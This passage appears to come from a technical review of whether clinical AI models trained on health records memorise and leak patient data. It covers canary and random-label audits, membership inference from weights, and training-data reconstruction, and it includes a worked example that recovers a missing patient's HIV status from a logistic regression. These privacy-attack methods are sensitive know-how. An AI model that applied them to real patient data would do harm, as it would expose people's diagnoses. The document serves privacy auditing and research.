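### What an attacker gains

An attacker who can supply 50 codes already knows a lot about the patient. In the pre-training data for the original EHRMamba, a visit averaged about 129 tokens, so the first 50 codes might cover less than half of one visit, but they would describe it down to individual drugs and blood tests. In MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author of the EHRMamba2 study, argues that there is very little risk if the attacker must know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory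 tests, because someone with that much access would have little need to attack a large foundation model for more.

This answer works for a stranger, but less well for someone who already has part of a record. A pharmacy knows a customer's drugs but often not the diagnoses behind them. A thief who steals a laboratory's files has dated test results. Such thefts are plausible, since MIT News reports 747 US breaches of health information in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people. The model might supply what these attackers lack. But the tests used the first 50 codes of a hospital record in order, which these attackers are unlikely to have. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest prompts built from a patient's medication history, which would be closer to what a pharmacy knows.

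At the other extreme, an attacker may know just enough to single out one patient. Stibbe and colleagues tested this case with short unique prefixes, which elicited a depression diagnosis no more often for training patients than for held-out ones.

A correct prediction gains the attacker nothing if they could have made it without the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) measured how much access to a model helps the attacker, using Texas hospital records. The target was a small neural network that predicts which operation a patient had, rather than a sequence model. The attacker knew everything in a record except the patient's ethnicity, and tried to pick out Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the data. The table shows how many of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses were right.

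| Other patients' records the attacker holds | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| With the model's outputs | 60 | 42 | 33 |

With 5,000 records, the attacker could do just as well without the model. With only 50, the model helped, but the result was still not far above the 28 expected from random guessing. Jayaraman and Evans found the same risk for people outside the training data, because the model revealed patterns in the population rather than memorised facts about individuals.

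A clinical foundation model could help an attacker in the same way, and probably more, since few outsiders have hospital records to build their own predictor from. That could harm people who have never visited the hospital, and leaving a patient out of the training data would not protect them. Memorisation accounts only for the extra accuracy on training patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues did not compare their 72% precision for mental illness with that of a simple classifier given the same 50 codes, so it is unclear how much, if anything, an attacker would gain from the model. An insurer who acted on the model's predictions would also penalise the 78 of 280 flagged patients who had no such diagnosis.

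## Telling a remembered record from a correct prediction

A clinical model can continue a patient's record correctly because it has memorised the record or because it has generalised from its training data, and two controls can tell these apart. An auditor can run the same test on held-out patients, whose records the model cannot have memorised. The auditor can also plant a random fact, called a canary, in each training record, which medical knowledge could not predict. In November 2026, Stibbe and colleagues used both controls in the most direct test so far of memorisation in a model of coded events.

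### The same test on held-out patients

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Ho, Lemley and Liang (2026) applied the first control to ten-token passages from Wikipedia. The language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it, so roughly a quarter of its apparent extractions were false positives. This rate could be higher for patient records, because hospital stays often end with the same few codes.

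To use this baseline, an auditor calculates the probability the model gives to the true continuation of each held-out record, then sets a cut-off that only 1% of these probabilities exceed. If 3% of training patients exceed the same cut-off, memorisation probably explains about two-thirds of those cases. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a sound extraction test should find nothing in held-out data. This is reasonable for long passages of prose, but a test on short runs of routine blood results would constantly fail it.

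This control is weak because it compares different people. The auditor needs large groups to average out the differences between them, and even then learns only that some training patients are affected, not which ones. Adding a held-out group to the prompting tests by Tonekaboni and colleagues would therefore not have shown whether the model memorised any particular patient's diagnosis.

### Planting a secret

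Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced canaries as a way around this problem. They added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to a model's training text, having chosen the nine digits at random. After training, they ranked all the numbers they could have chosen by the probability the model gave to each. They call the result exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

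Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible secrets, and the most probable secret has rank 1. With a billion possible numbers, exposure can reach 29.9, while a secret ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. In this example the planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

Because the secret is chosen at random, the auditor knows the error rate without needing a held-out group. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* proves that if the model has learned nothing about the secret, the secret has at most a $k/|\mathcal{R}|$ chance of ranking among the top $k$. An exposure of 10 or more would therefore occur by chance less than once in a thousand canaries. An auditor who plants thousands of canaries will still find a few with exposures that high, so *A Note On Interpreting Canary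 Exposure* (2023) recommends comparing the combined results with random guessing.

Exposure can reveal memorisation long before anyone can extract the secret. When Carlini and colleagues planted numbers with about 30 bits of randomness, they could always extract those with an estimated exposure above 33, and never those below 31. (The estimate can exceed the true maximum.) *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) likewise compares the probability of a planted code with those of its alternatives, because this can detect slight memorisation when the model's generated answers show none.

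Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, by planting canaries among a billion training sequences. A canary that appeared once had negligible exposure, and one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. The method also works outside language. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements from their past locations.

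### One random label per patient

Stibbe and colleagues randomly gave half the patients the label A and half the label B. They added the label as a token to each patient's trajectory, just before the marker that closes the record. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) describes a similar test on image classifiers, in which an attacker had to pick which of two random wrong labels an image had received.

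With only two possible secrets, exposure is 1 if the true label is the more probable one and 0 if it is not. This throws away how strongly the model favours one label, so Stibbe and colleagues built a finer score. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for each token. The probability of a token is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its logit. If we consider only the two labels, the true one therefore has the probability

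$$\pi=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{other}}}}=\sigma(z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{other}})$$

where $z$ is a logit and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. A probability of one half means that the model has no preference. Doubling $\pi$ and subtracting 1 moves this neutral point to zero and gives the memorisation score:

$$\mu=2\sigma(z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{other}})-1$$

The score runs from −1, for complete confidence in the wrong label, to 1, for complete confidence in the right one. Solving for the gap between the logits gives

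$$z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{other}}=\ln\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}$$

A score of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of $\ln(1.1/0.9)$, or about 0.20, and a probability of only 55% for the true label. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of about 1.10 and a probability of 75%.

One patient's score proves nothing, because the model may favour a label by accident. Suppose it gives A a probability of 55% for a patient it has not memorised. The score is then 0.1 if the patient received A and −0.1 if the patient received B, and the two are equally likely. Across many patients, accidental scores should therefore balance around zero. The excess-tail statistic measures any imbalance beyond a threshold $\gamma$:

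$$\tau(\gamma)=\frac{\#\{i:\mu_i>\gamma\}-\#\{i:\mu_i<-\gamma\}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of patients. If the model has memorised no labels, $\tau$ should be close to zero at every threshold.

### Reconstruction and depression in the Boston model

The Boston model is a GPT-2-style transformer with 49.5 million parameters. Stibbe and colleagues tested its early, lowest-loss and final checkpoints.

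The reconstruction test used 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, each with at least 500 tokens. The model always generated tokens 401 to 500 by greedy decoding, but the number of preceding tokens it received varied. Because the target stayed the same, any improvement had to come from the additional context.

Accuracy rose with context in both groups. It was higher for training patients only at the two later checkpoints, and only when the model received 320 to 400 tokens. The gap was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a token in the 100-token target. This is weak evidence by itself. If accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of this size would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. But the researchers used the same patients at every checkpoint, so a chance difference between the groups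 would probably have appeared at the early checkpoint too. The test excluded more than half of all patients because their records are shorter than 500 tokens.

The second test used the short unique prefixes described earlier, for 300 training and 300 held-out patients with depression. Stibbe and colleagues sampled 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens from each prefix. They also tested patients without depression, matched on prefix length and approximately on record length. The table shows how many continuations contained the diagnosis.

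| Patients and checkpoint | Training | Held-out | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, early | 15.5% | 14.9% | +0.58 (−1.43 to +2.65) |
| Depression, lowest loss | 16.4% | 16.8% | −0.47 (−2.63 to +1.62) |
| Depression, final | 16.0% | 17.4% | −1.45 (−3.58 to +0.62) |
| No depression, lowest loss | 11.0% | 12.0% | −1.02 (−2.68 to +0.63) |

All four intervals include zero. The model produced the diagnosis about five points more often for patients with depression than for those without it, but the difference was almost as large among held-out patients (4.9 points) as among training patients (5.4 points). Even these short prefixes evidently contained a few clues, which the model used about as well for patients outside its training data. Without the held-out group, an auditor could easily have mistaken the difference for memorisation.

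The intervals do not rule out that a few patients are exposed. At the checkpoint with the lowest loss, the upper limit of 1.62 points is what we would see if the model disclosed the diagnosis of five or six of the 300 training patients every time. For about a third of the patients, depression first appears after the 1,000th token of the record. The sampled continuations mostly ended before that point, so the test could have missed these diagnoses even if the model had memorised the records perfectly. Depression also affects about 12% of patients, so chance disclosures are frequent and a small excess is hard to detect. An excess would be easier to detect with a rare diagnosis, but there would be fewer patients to test.

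### What the random labels revealed

For the label test, Stibbe and colleagues gave the model trained with labels each patient's history and compared its probabilities for A and B.

| Checkpoint | AUROC, training patients (95% confidence interval) | AUROC, held-out patients | Training patients with $\mu$ above 0.1 / below −0.1 | $\tau(0.1)$ | Training patients with $\mu$ above 0.5 / below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
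| Early | 0.512 (0.510–0.515) | 0.503 | 39,631 / 37,508 | 0.009 | 0 / 0 |
| Lowest loss | 0.549 (0.547–0.551) | 0.500 | 30,529 / 22,311 | 0.036 | 1 / 1 |
| Final | 0.548 (0.546–0.551) | 0.498 | 32,017 / 23,952 | 0.035 | 0 / 1 |
| Overtrained on 1,000 patients | 1.000 (1.000–1.000) | 0.500 | 991 / 4 | 0.987 | 979 / 2 |

The full-scale model clearly memorised something. At the checkpoint with the lowest loss, 8,218 more patients scored above 0.1 than below −0.1, far too many to be chance. Among held-out patients, the counts were 3,354 and 3,224, a difference compatible with chance. But the model memorised only weakly, since its average score of 0.008 means it gave the true label a probability of about 50.4%. If an attacker guessed the more probable label for only the 52,840 patients with scores above 0.1 or below −0.1, 57.8% of the guesses would be right.

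The counts at the higher threshold are reassuring only about this kind of secret, because each label holds one bit and appears once, after everything else in the record. A rare diagnosis can recur at every admission and affect the drugs and tests around it, which gives the model many more chances to memorise it. But the model can partly predict a real diagnosis from medical knowledge, whereas it can reduce its loss on a random label only by memorising it. Label recovery could therefore overstate or understate how well the model retains clinical facts.

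The label test also favours the attacker, who supplies the patient's history right up to the label. The depression test used the shortest possible prefixes, which may explain why it found no memorisation when the label test did.

Strictly, the labels measure memorisation only in the model that trained on them. Across five clinical prediction tasks, that model had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.817 for the model without labels. Their losses were also nearly identical, so the two models probably memorise to a similar degree. These results come from one small model design and one hospital's records. Developers who train a larger model, or train on far fewer patients, cannot assume the same result.

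### The model overtrained on 1,000 patients

A weak result can mean that a model has memorised little or that the test is poor. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, therefore trained a model of the same size on only 1,000 patients, long past the point where it stopped improving on other patients. It made about 1,100 passes over the training records, roughly twice as many as the full-scale model had made by its best checkpoint. The capacity estimates suggest that its far greater capacity per patient probably mattered more than the extra passes.

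The training patients' average label score was 0.969, and the model could also reproduce their records. For the 406 training patients with long enough trajectories, the model reconstructed tokens 401 to 500 with nearly perfect accuracy when given enough context. For held-out patients, accuracy stayed low and barely improved with more context. A clinical foundation model can therefore reveal a real record to someone who knows enough of its beginning, at least when a developer trains it this badly. Both tests can detect this, and neither found anything like it in the full-scale model.

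An attacker who saw only a very confident prediction could not tell whether it came from memory. The overtrained model gave one label a probability above 75% for 81% of the held-out patients, although it had never trained on their records. It was right for 11,536 and wrong for 11,588.

Ideally, a patient's label score would also predict how easily an attacker could reconstruct that patient's record. An auditor could then find the most exposed patients with one quick calculation per patient. The overtrained model is unsuitable for checking whether this works, because nearly all its label scores were close to the maximum. Success on such an extreme case also doesn't establish that either test could find ten memorised patients among 228,508.

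### Auditing from one training run

Canaries can also test a developer's claim of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model. The strength of the guarantee is $\varepsilon$, and smaller values are stronger. Traditionally, auditors checked it by training hundreds of models with and without a single canary. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to use many canaries in one model instead:

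1. Toss a fair coin for each canary, and include it in the training data only if the coin lands heads.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score each canary, for instance by how much training reduced the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Compare the number of correct guesses with the most that the claimed $\varepsilon$ allows.

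In its simplest form, differential privacy limits the chance that any one guess is right to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 73% for $\varepsilon=1$ and 98.2% for $\varepsilon=4$. Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses behaves at worst like a series of independent tosses of a coin with this bias. If an auditor gets many more right, the claimed guarantee must be false.

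The patient labels suit this method because each was already assigned at random and one training run tests them all. If we treat the 52,840 guesses above as independent, a success rate of 57.8% rules out any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.30 for the privacy of a label, with 95% confidence. For the overtrained model, 979 correct guesses out of 981 rule out any $\varepsilon$ below about 5. These figures are rough because the researchers fixed the total number of A and B labels and did not choose the threshold of 0.1 to suit this calculation. They are also only lower limits. A proven upper limit of 0.30 would be a strong guarantee, but these models have no guarantee because nobody trained them with differential privacy.

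*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats an audit as a message sent through a noisy channel. If the label scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.549 means that about 0.005 bits of each one-bit label gets through, or about 1,200 bits across all 228,508 patients.

Single-run audits tend to underestimate leakage. When Steinke and colleagues audited image classifiers with a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 4, they could demonstrate only 1.8, even though they observed every step of training. Auditors who saw only the final model did worse as the developers added more ordinary training data. Very large numbers of canaries also weakened the audit, perhaps because the model lacked the capacity to memorise them all. Canaries can also mask each other, especially if they are similar (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, *Detectability without Interference*, 2026). In the Boston data, a quarter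 of patients have 128 tokens or fewer. If two such patients have almost the same history but opposite labels, training on one will partly undo what the model learned from the other.

Whether an audit detects leakage can depend on the type of canary. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned language models on emails and compared several types. The best were unusual but readable texts, which they generated by making a language model sample less probable words than normal. In some models trained with differential privacy, these canaries revealed leakage when every other type gave an insignificant result. Strings of random tokens were often harder for the models to memorise, unless they appeared 30 times. Mitchell and colleagues consider low measured leakage necessary for privacy, but often not sufficient.

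Future audits of clinical models could adapt this approach. An auditor could invent patients with unusual but plausible histories, include a random half of them in the training data, and repeat some of them to imitate chronic illness. Because the patients are invented, the auditor could inspect and publish their records freely. Longer codes would also help, because a guess between two labels is right by luck half the time, however confident the model is. Ten such labels, assigned at random, have 1,024 possible combinations, so if the model ranked a patient's true combination first, the auditor would have good evidence that it had memorised that patient's code.

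## What access to the weights and embeddings adds

All the tests so far give a model part of a record and examine its output. An attacker who has the model's weights (its trained parameters) can also try to reconstruct the training data from them. This has succeeded with very small networks, but results on transformers are much weaker.

### What the weights contain

The Boston model consists of 49.5 million numerical weights, none of which belongs to a particular patient. They start out random, and each training step uses the gradient to move them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In 500 passes through the training data, a typical patient's record contributes to hundreds of these steps, each of which adjusts weights throughout the network and also reflects other patients' records. The vocabulary supplied with the weights may reveal a little directly, since a code for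 a very rare disease suggests that someone in the training data had it.

An attacker with a private copy of the model can run every query-based attack without limits or logging, and can also train the model further. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for this further training, and detects training text more reliably than attacks that only observe a fixed model.

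Knolle and colleagues consider access to a model's parameters a larger threat than the queries they tested, but they left it out of their June audit because they judged it unrealistic for careful deployments. However, anyone can already download the weights of ETHOS.

### Membership scores from gradients

Researchers disagree about whether the weights reveal more about membership than the loss does. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that they do not. They assumed that training on records $z_1,\dots,z_n$ produces weights $\theta$ with probability

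$$P(\theta)\propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta,z_i)\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a record and $T$ is the amount of randomness in training. Adding a record $z$ multiplies this by $e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}$ and rescales the result. If the attacker knows the other training records, the log-odds that $z$ was in the training data therefore change by

$$\frac{\tau(z)-\ell(\theta,z)}{T}$$

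where $\tau(z)$ is the typical loss on $z$ among models trained without it. The weights affect this only through the loss, so an attacker who knows the loss has no use for them. The attacker does need $\tau(z)$, which makes this an argument for reference models, as in LiRA, and not for a single cut-off on raw loss. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still gives the same argument as a reason to study only query-based attacks.

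Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, replied that ordinary training does not produce weights with these probabilities, because it moves in steps of finite size. They derived a score that also uses gradients. Without the terms for weight decay, which keeps weights small, it is

$$s(z)=\frac{\ell(\theta,z)}{1+\mu}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{n}+2\,g_{\text{rest}}\cdot g\right)$$

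Here $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are the momentum and learning rate used in training, and $n$ is the number of records. The vector $g$ estimates the size and direction of the record's effect on the weights. The attacker calculates it by multiplying the record's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. The vector $g_{\text{rest}}$ is the corresponding effect of all the other training records.

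The sign of the bracket indicates whether $z$ was in the training data. Training tends to settle where the gradients of all the training records cancel. If $z$ was one of those records, the gradients of the others must offset its own, so $g_{\text{rest}}$ is about $-g/n$ and the bracket is about $-\lVert g\rVert^2/n$. If $z$ was not in the training data, the other gradients cancel without it, and the bracket is about $+\lVert g\rVert^2/n$. On one dataset of shopping records, the bracket alone reached an AUROC of 0.779, compared with 0.791 for the full score.

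The table shows results from three other tests, with true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate in brackets.

| Attack | Shopping records | Odd or even digits | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.531 (0.00%) | 0.500 (0.09%) | 0.507 (0.10%) |
| LiRA, 127 reference models | 0.644 (0.98%) | 0.568 (0.63%) | 0.578 (0.63%) |
| Score from the weights | 0.703 (7.52%) | 0.542 (0.51%) | 0.594 (0.89%) |

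On the shopping records, an attack using the weights exposed almost eight times as many people as LiRA at the strict cut-off. But the attacker needs to know every other training record, and Suri and colleagues found that the score became much worse without that knowledge. They also tried a query-based attack with the same knowledge. It reached 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the attack using the weights, and they concluded that the advantage comes mainly from the weights. However, ordinary LiRA reached 0.767 with less information, so their query-based attack was a weak benchmark.

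A hospital knows all its training records, so it could use the score to audit its own model without training any reference models. This would take a lot of computation and memory. The largest network in the table has about 22,500 parameters, and a full Hessian for the Boston model would take up about 10 petabytes. Approximations avoid storing the full Hessian and worked almost as well on the small networks. A more serious problem is the theory's assumption that removing one record barely changes the curvature. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold except for outliers, which are the patients a privacy audit most needs to measure.

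### Solving for one missing record

A model's weights can reveal the contents of a training record. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) studies an attacker who has the weights and knows the training method and every training record except one. If the model is a logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record exactly.

Suppose a hospital publishes a logistic regression that predicts readmission from a set of features, including a constant that equals 1 for every patient. Each patient's gradient is the model's error (the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1) multiplied by each of the patient's features. At the best fit, these gradients add up to zero across all patients.

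| | Constant | Age | HIV | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the known patients | −0.4 | −20.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| The missing patient's gradient | 0.4 | 20.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Divided by the error, 0.4 | 1 | 52 | 1 | 0 |

The missing patient is 52 and has HIV but not diabetes. The error is positive, so the hospital did not readmit this patient. The calculation needs precise coefficients, but it works whether or not the model is overfit.

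Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to do the inversion:

1. Take the known training data, add one substitute image, and train a copy of the target model.
2. Repeat this with thousands of different substitutes.
3. Train a "reconstructor" network to predict the substitute image from the weights of each copy.
4. Give the reconstructor the real model's weights.

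The attack was tested on image classifiers with about 8,000 parameters (for handwritten digits) and 55,000 (for small colour photographs). The average squared error of the reconstructions was 0.0089 for digits and 0.0049 for photographs, compared with 0.0232 and 0.0291 for the closest images the attacker already had. The classifiers were not badly overfit, since their training and test accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point for digits and 5 for photographs.

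The attack failed when the attacker did not know the random weights from which training began. Errors rose to 0.0695 and 0.0931, and even 5 million copies of the digit classifier did not help. A developer who trains a model from scratch can keep the starting weights secret, but when a hospital fine-tunes a public model, the attacker can download them.

Even this attack did not need the final weights. When the attacker saw only the classifier's raw output scores on a few hundred images, the error was 0.0110 for digits and 0.0198 for photographs. The error for photographs was four times the error with the weights, but still lower than that of the closest image the attacker already had. A 2025 survey of data reconstruction, also titled *SoK*, found that access to parameters improved several attacks but not all.

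For a clinical model, training time alone would rule this method out. The method needed about 8,000 model copies to beat the closest-image benchmark on digits. At four days each, training 8,000 copies of the Boston model would take one machine about 88 years.

### Solving for many records at once

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered images without knowing any of the training data. They relied on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes. If training continues long after the network classifies every example correctly, the weights approach a solution of this equation, apart from their overall scale:

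$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is a training example and $y_i$ is its label, either 1 or −1. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is zero unless the example lies on the margin, meaning it is among those the network classifies least decisively. The weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients from these borderline examples. The attacker starts with random noise in place of the examples, then adjusts the noise and the coefficients until the sum matches the known weights.

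Haim and colleagues tested this on networks with three fully connected layers, each trained on 500 images for a million passes until the loss was below 0.000001. They recovered dozens of recognisable images, with some noise. As the theory predicts, the good reconstructions came from examples on the margin. In a clinical classifier, such examples would probably include many atypical patients. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder, although *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to datasets ten times as large.

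Data that matches the weights isn't necessarily the real training data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that infinitely many other datasets can satisfy the same equation. An attacker can often merge two examples into a weighted average, or split one into two on opposite sides of it, without changing the sum. If the training examples don't vary in every direction, the false solutions can be arbitrarily far from the real training data. Haim and colleagues had limited their search by requiring pixel values to stay within the valid range, and Refael and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse as the attacker knew less about such limits.

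The merged solutions would be a particular problem with patient data, because a blend of two patients can look like a plausible third person. An attacker might then attribute the blended record to a real person.

### Why transformers are harder to attack

Haim and colleagues' method depends on small adjustments to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that such adjustments are impossible when a model looks up each token in a fixed list. But discrete tokens could also help an attacker, because there is no valid code halfway between two drugs, which would rule out many of the false solutions. Nobody seems to have tested whether that benefit outweighs the difficulty of the search.

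The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, because it excludes networks with connections that skip layers. And it requires a model that fits its training data almost perfectly. Large language models often train on each text only about once and stop far short of this. The Boston model made hundreds of passes over its training data, but hospital events are so hard to predict that its fit is far from perfect, even on training patients.

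The amount of training data is a further obstacle. Haim and colleagues attribute their success partly to having more equations (one per weight) than unknowns (one per pixel value). Their network for colour photographs had about 4.1 million weights and 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The Boston model has 49.5 million weights and 290 million training tokens, so even if each token counts as one unknown, there are far too few equations. For the version overtrained on 1,000 patients, with about 1.3 million tokens, equations would outnumber unknowns, which would favour the attacker.

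More recent work on transformers mostly does not attempt exact reconstruction. Morris, Yin and colleagues compared a public base model with its fine-tuned version, then searched a large public collection for texts that would move the base model's weights in the same direction as fine-tuning had. They selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages as a substitute for the 10,000 news articles used to fine-tune a GPT-2 model. A new model trained on these passages classified news with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% when trained on random passages and 88% when trained on the real data.

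This method recovers what the model learned from its training data, but not the data itself. In a similar test on Llama 3.2 models, training on the selected texts also produced much better models than training on random texts, but both sets of texts had almost the same measured similarity to the real texts. An attacker who used this method on a model fine-tuned by a specialist clinic might learn what kind of patients the clinic treats, but would not obtain their records.

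*Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) encodes documents in small sets of extra weights, called LoRA parameters, and tests whether the text can be rebuilt from them. A decoder trained on almost 30,000 documents recovered less than 9% of the two-word sequences in new documents. A stronger decoder wrote fluent text but still missed the key facts. The researchers were testing their own privacy method, so a determined attacker might do better.

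Researchers continue to develop the theory of data reconstruction for simpler networks. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reconstructs inputs from the change in a network's weights during training, but assumes that the inputs are vectors of equal length and that training minimises squared error. Neither assumption fits a model that predicts the next medical code.

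### Embeddings

An embedding can reveal either the history that somebody has just entered or something the model retained from training. Recovering the entered history doesn't require memorisation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models give different inputs different internal representations, and found no two inputs with the same one in billions of tests on six models. Someone who stole a transformer's stored embeddings and had its weights could therefore, in principle, work out the histories behind them, including those of patients who were never in the training data. Hospitals should protect stored embeddings as carefully as the records themselves.

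Tonekaboni and colleagues looked for memorisation using probes, which are small classifiers trained on embeddings. They gave EHRMamba2 the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of each record, kept the resulting embeddings fixed, and trained the probes to predict the same three groups of sensitive diagnoses as in their prompting test. They trained some probes on a separate test cohort and others on part of the model's own training data. AUROCs ranged from 0.500 to 0.566. The table compares the results for 50 codes with those from the model's own continuations.

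| Diagnosis group | Probe, separate cohort | Probe, 20% of training data | Model's continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.566 | 0.544 | 0.742 |
| Substance abuse | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.751 |
| Mental illness | 0.566 | 0.500 | 0.724 |

Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that sensitive information is difficult to extract from the embeddings alone. But the model predicted these diagnoses much better from prompts of the same length than the probes did from the embeddings. Either the probes were poor or the embeddings left out much of what the network had computed. Many of the probes' AUROCs are exactly 0.500, and several of those probes have an F1 of zero, which is typical of a classifier that gives every patient the same answer.

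The researchers checked their method on the toy model of digit sequences. A probe trained on 1% of the data reached an AUROC of 0.876, and one trained on 20% reached 0.934. However, the toy model stored the secret in an embedding dimension reserved for it, which made the secret very easy to find. A real network could spread a memorised diagnosis across hundreds of dimensions, mixed with other information it has computed about the patient.

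A successful probe wouldn't prove memorisation, because it could be inferring the diagnosis from the rest of the record. If the first 50 codes include an HIV drug, a good embedding should allow a probe to identify HIV in a patient the model has never trained on. Hospitals train classifiers on embeddings in the same way to predict diagnoses. Tonekaboni and colleagues nevertheless treat success as a sign that the model has memorised sensitive information, and consider it most worrying when the probe was trained on a separate cohort.

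An auditor would again need held-out patients or random labels to tell the difference. The label test by Stibbe and colleagues is already close to such a probe, because the final layer of a GPT-2-style network computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last internal representation. The test's slight success on training patients shows that those representations carried a faint trace of memorised labels. A probe trained specifically to find the labels might detect more.

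## Models trained on clinical notes compared with models of coded events

The clearest evidence that a clinical model can reveal a named patient's diagnosis comes from language models trained on clinical notes, the free text in which doctors and nurses describe each visit. In one test from June 2026, a model given a patient's name, date of birth and appointment details often disclosed that patient's abortion or HIV diagnosis. Among models of coded events, only the one overtrained on 1,000 patients has leaked on a similar scale. Notes and coded events differ in several ways that could explain the gap, but researchers have tested only some of them.

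### An early failure to link names with diagnoses

The first attempts to recover patient information from models trained on clinical notes found very little. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) used notes from MIMIC-III, an older de-identified collection from the same Boston hospital. They filled in the missing patient names with invented ones and trained BERT, an encoder that learns by predicting hidden words, on the notes. They then gave it sentences of the form "Mr Smith is a patient with ___" and ranked possible conditions by how well each fitted the blank.

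For diagnosis codes, the basic model reached an AUROC of 0.614. That is better than chance, but ranking conditions by how common they are, without using the patient's name, gave 0.926. Another model, trained only on sentences that paired each patient's name with one of that patient's conditions, reached 0.784 on conditions extracted from the notes, well below the 0.933 for ranking by frequency. A probe trained on the embeddings did slightly better without the name than with it.

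Lehman and colleagues warned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. BERT fills in missing words and is poorly suited to continuing a note. Also, only about a tenth of the notes they used mentioned the patient's name.

### Prompting with a name and an appointment

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested a much larger model on notes that still contained real names and dates. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of 192 American family practices, an average of 14 notes per patient. They included only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses because they wanted an upper bound on the harm a leak could do.

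The researchers imagined attackers with increasing knowledge of the patient. The first knows only the patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children, as an acquaintance might. The next also has the patient's name, and another adds a partial list of medicines, excluding any that would reveal the diagnosis. A fourth attacker has the name, date of birth, date of the latest visit, provider's name and practice location, all of which could appear in an appointment reminder. The model wrote a note from each prompt, and GPT-5 judged whether the note attributed the diagnosis to the patient.

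For each diagnosis, the researchers compared 200 training patients with 200 held-out patients, matched on age, sex and number of notes. About half of each group had the diagnosis. The held-out figures below are the training figures minus the reported gap between the groups.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion, training | HIV, training | Average of six diagnoses, training | Average, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
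| Public facts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Public facts and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.568 | 0.548 |
| Public facts, name and medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.593 | 0.569 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.739 | 0.516 |

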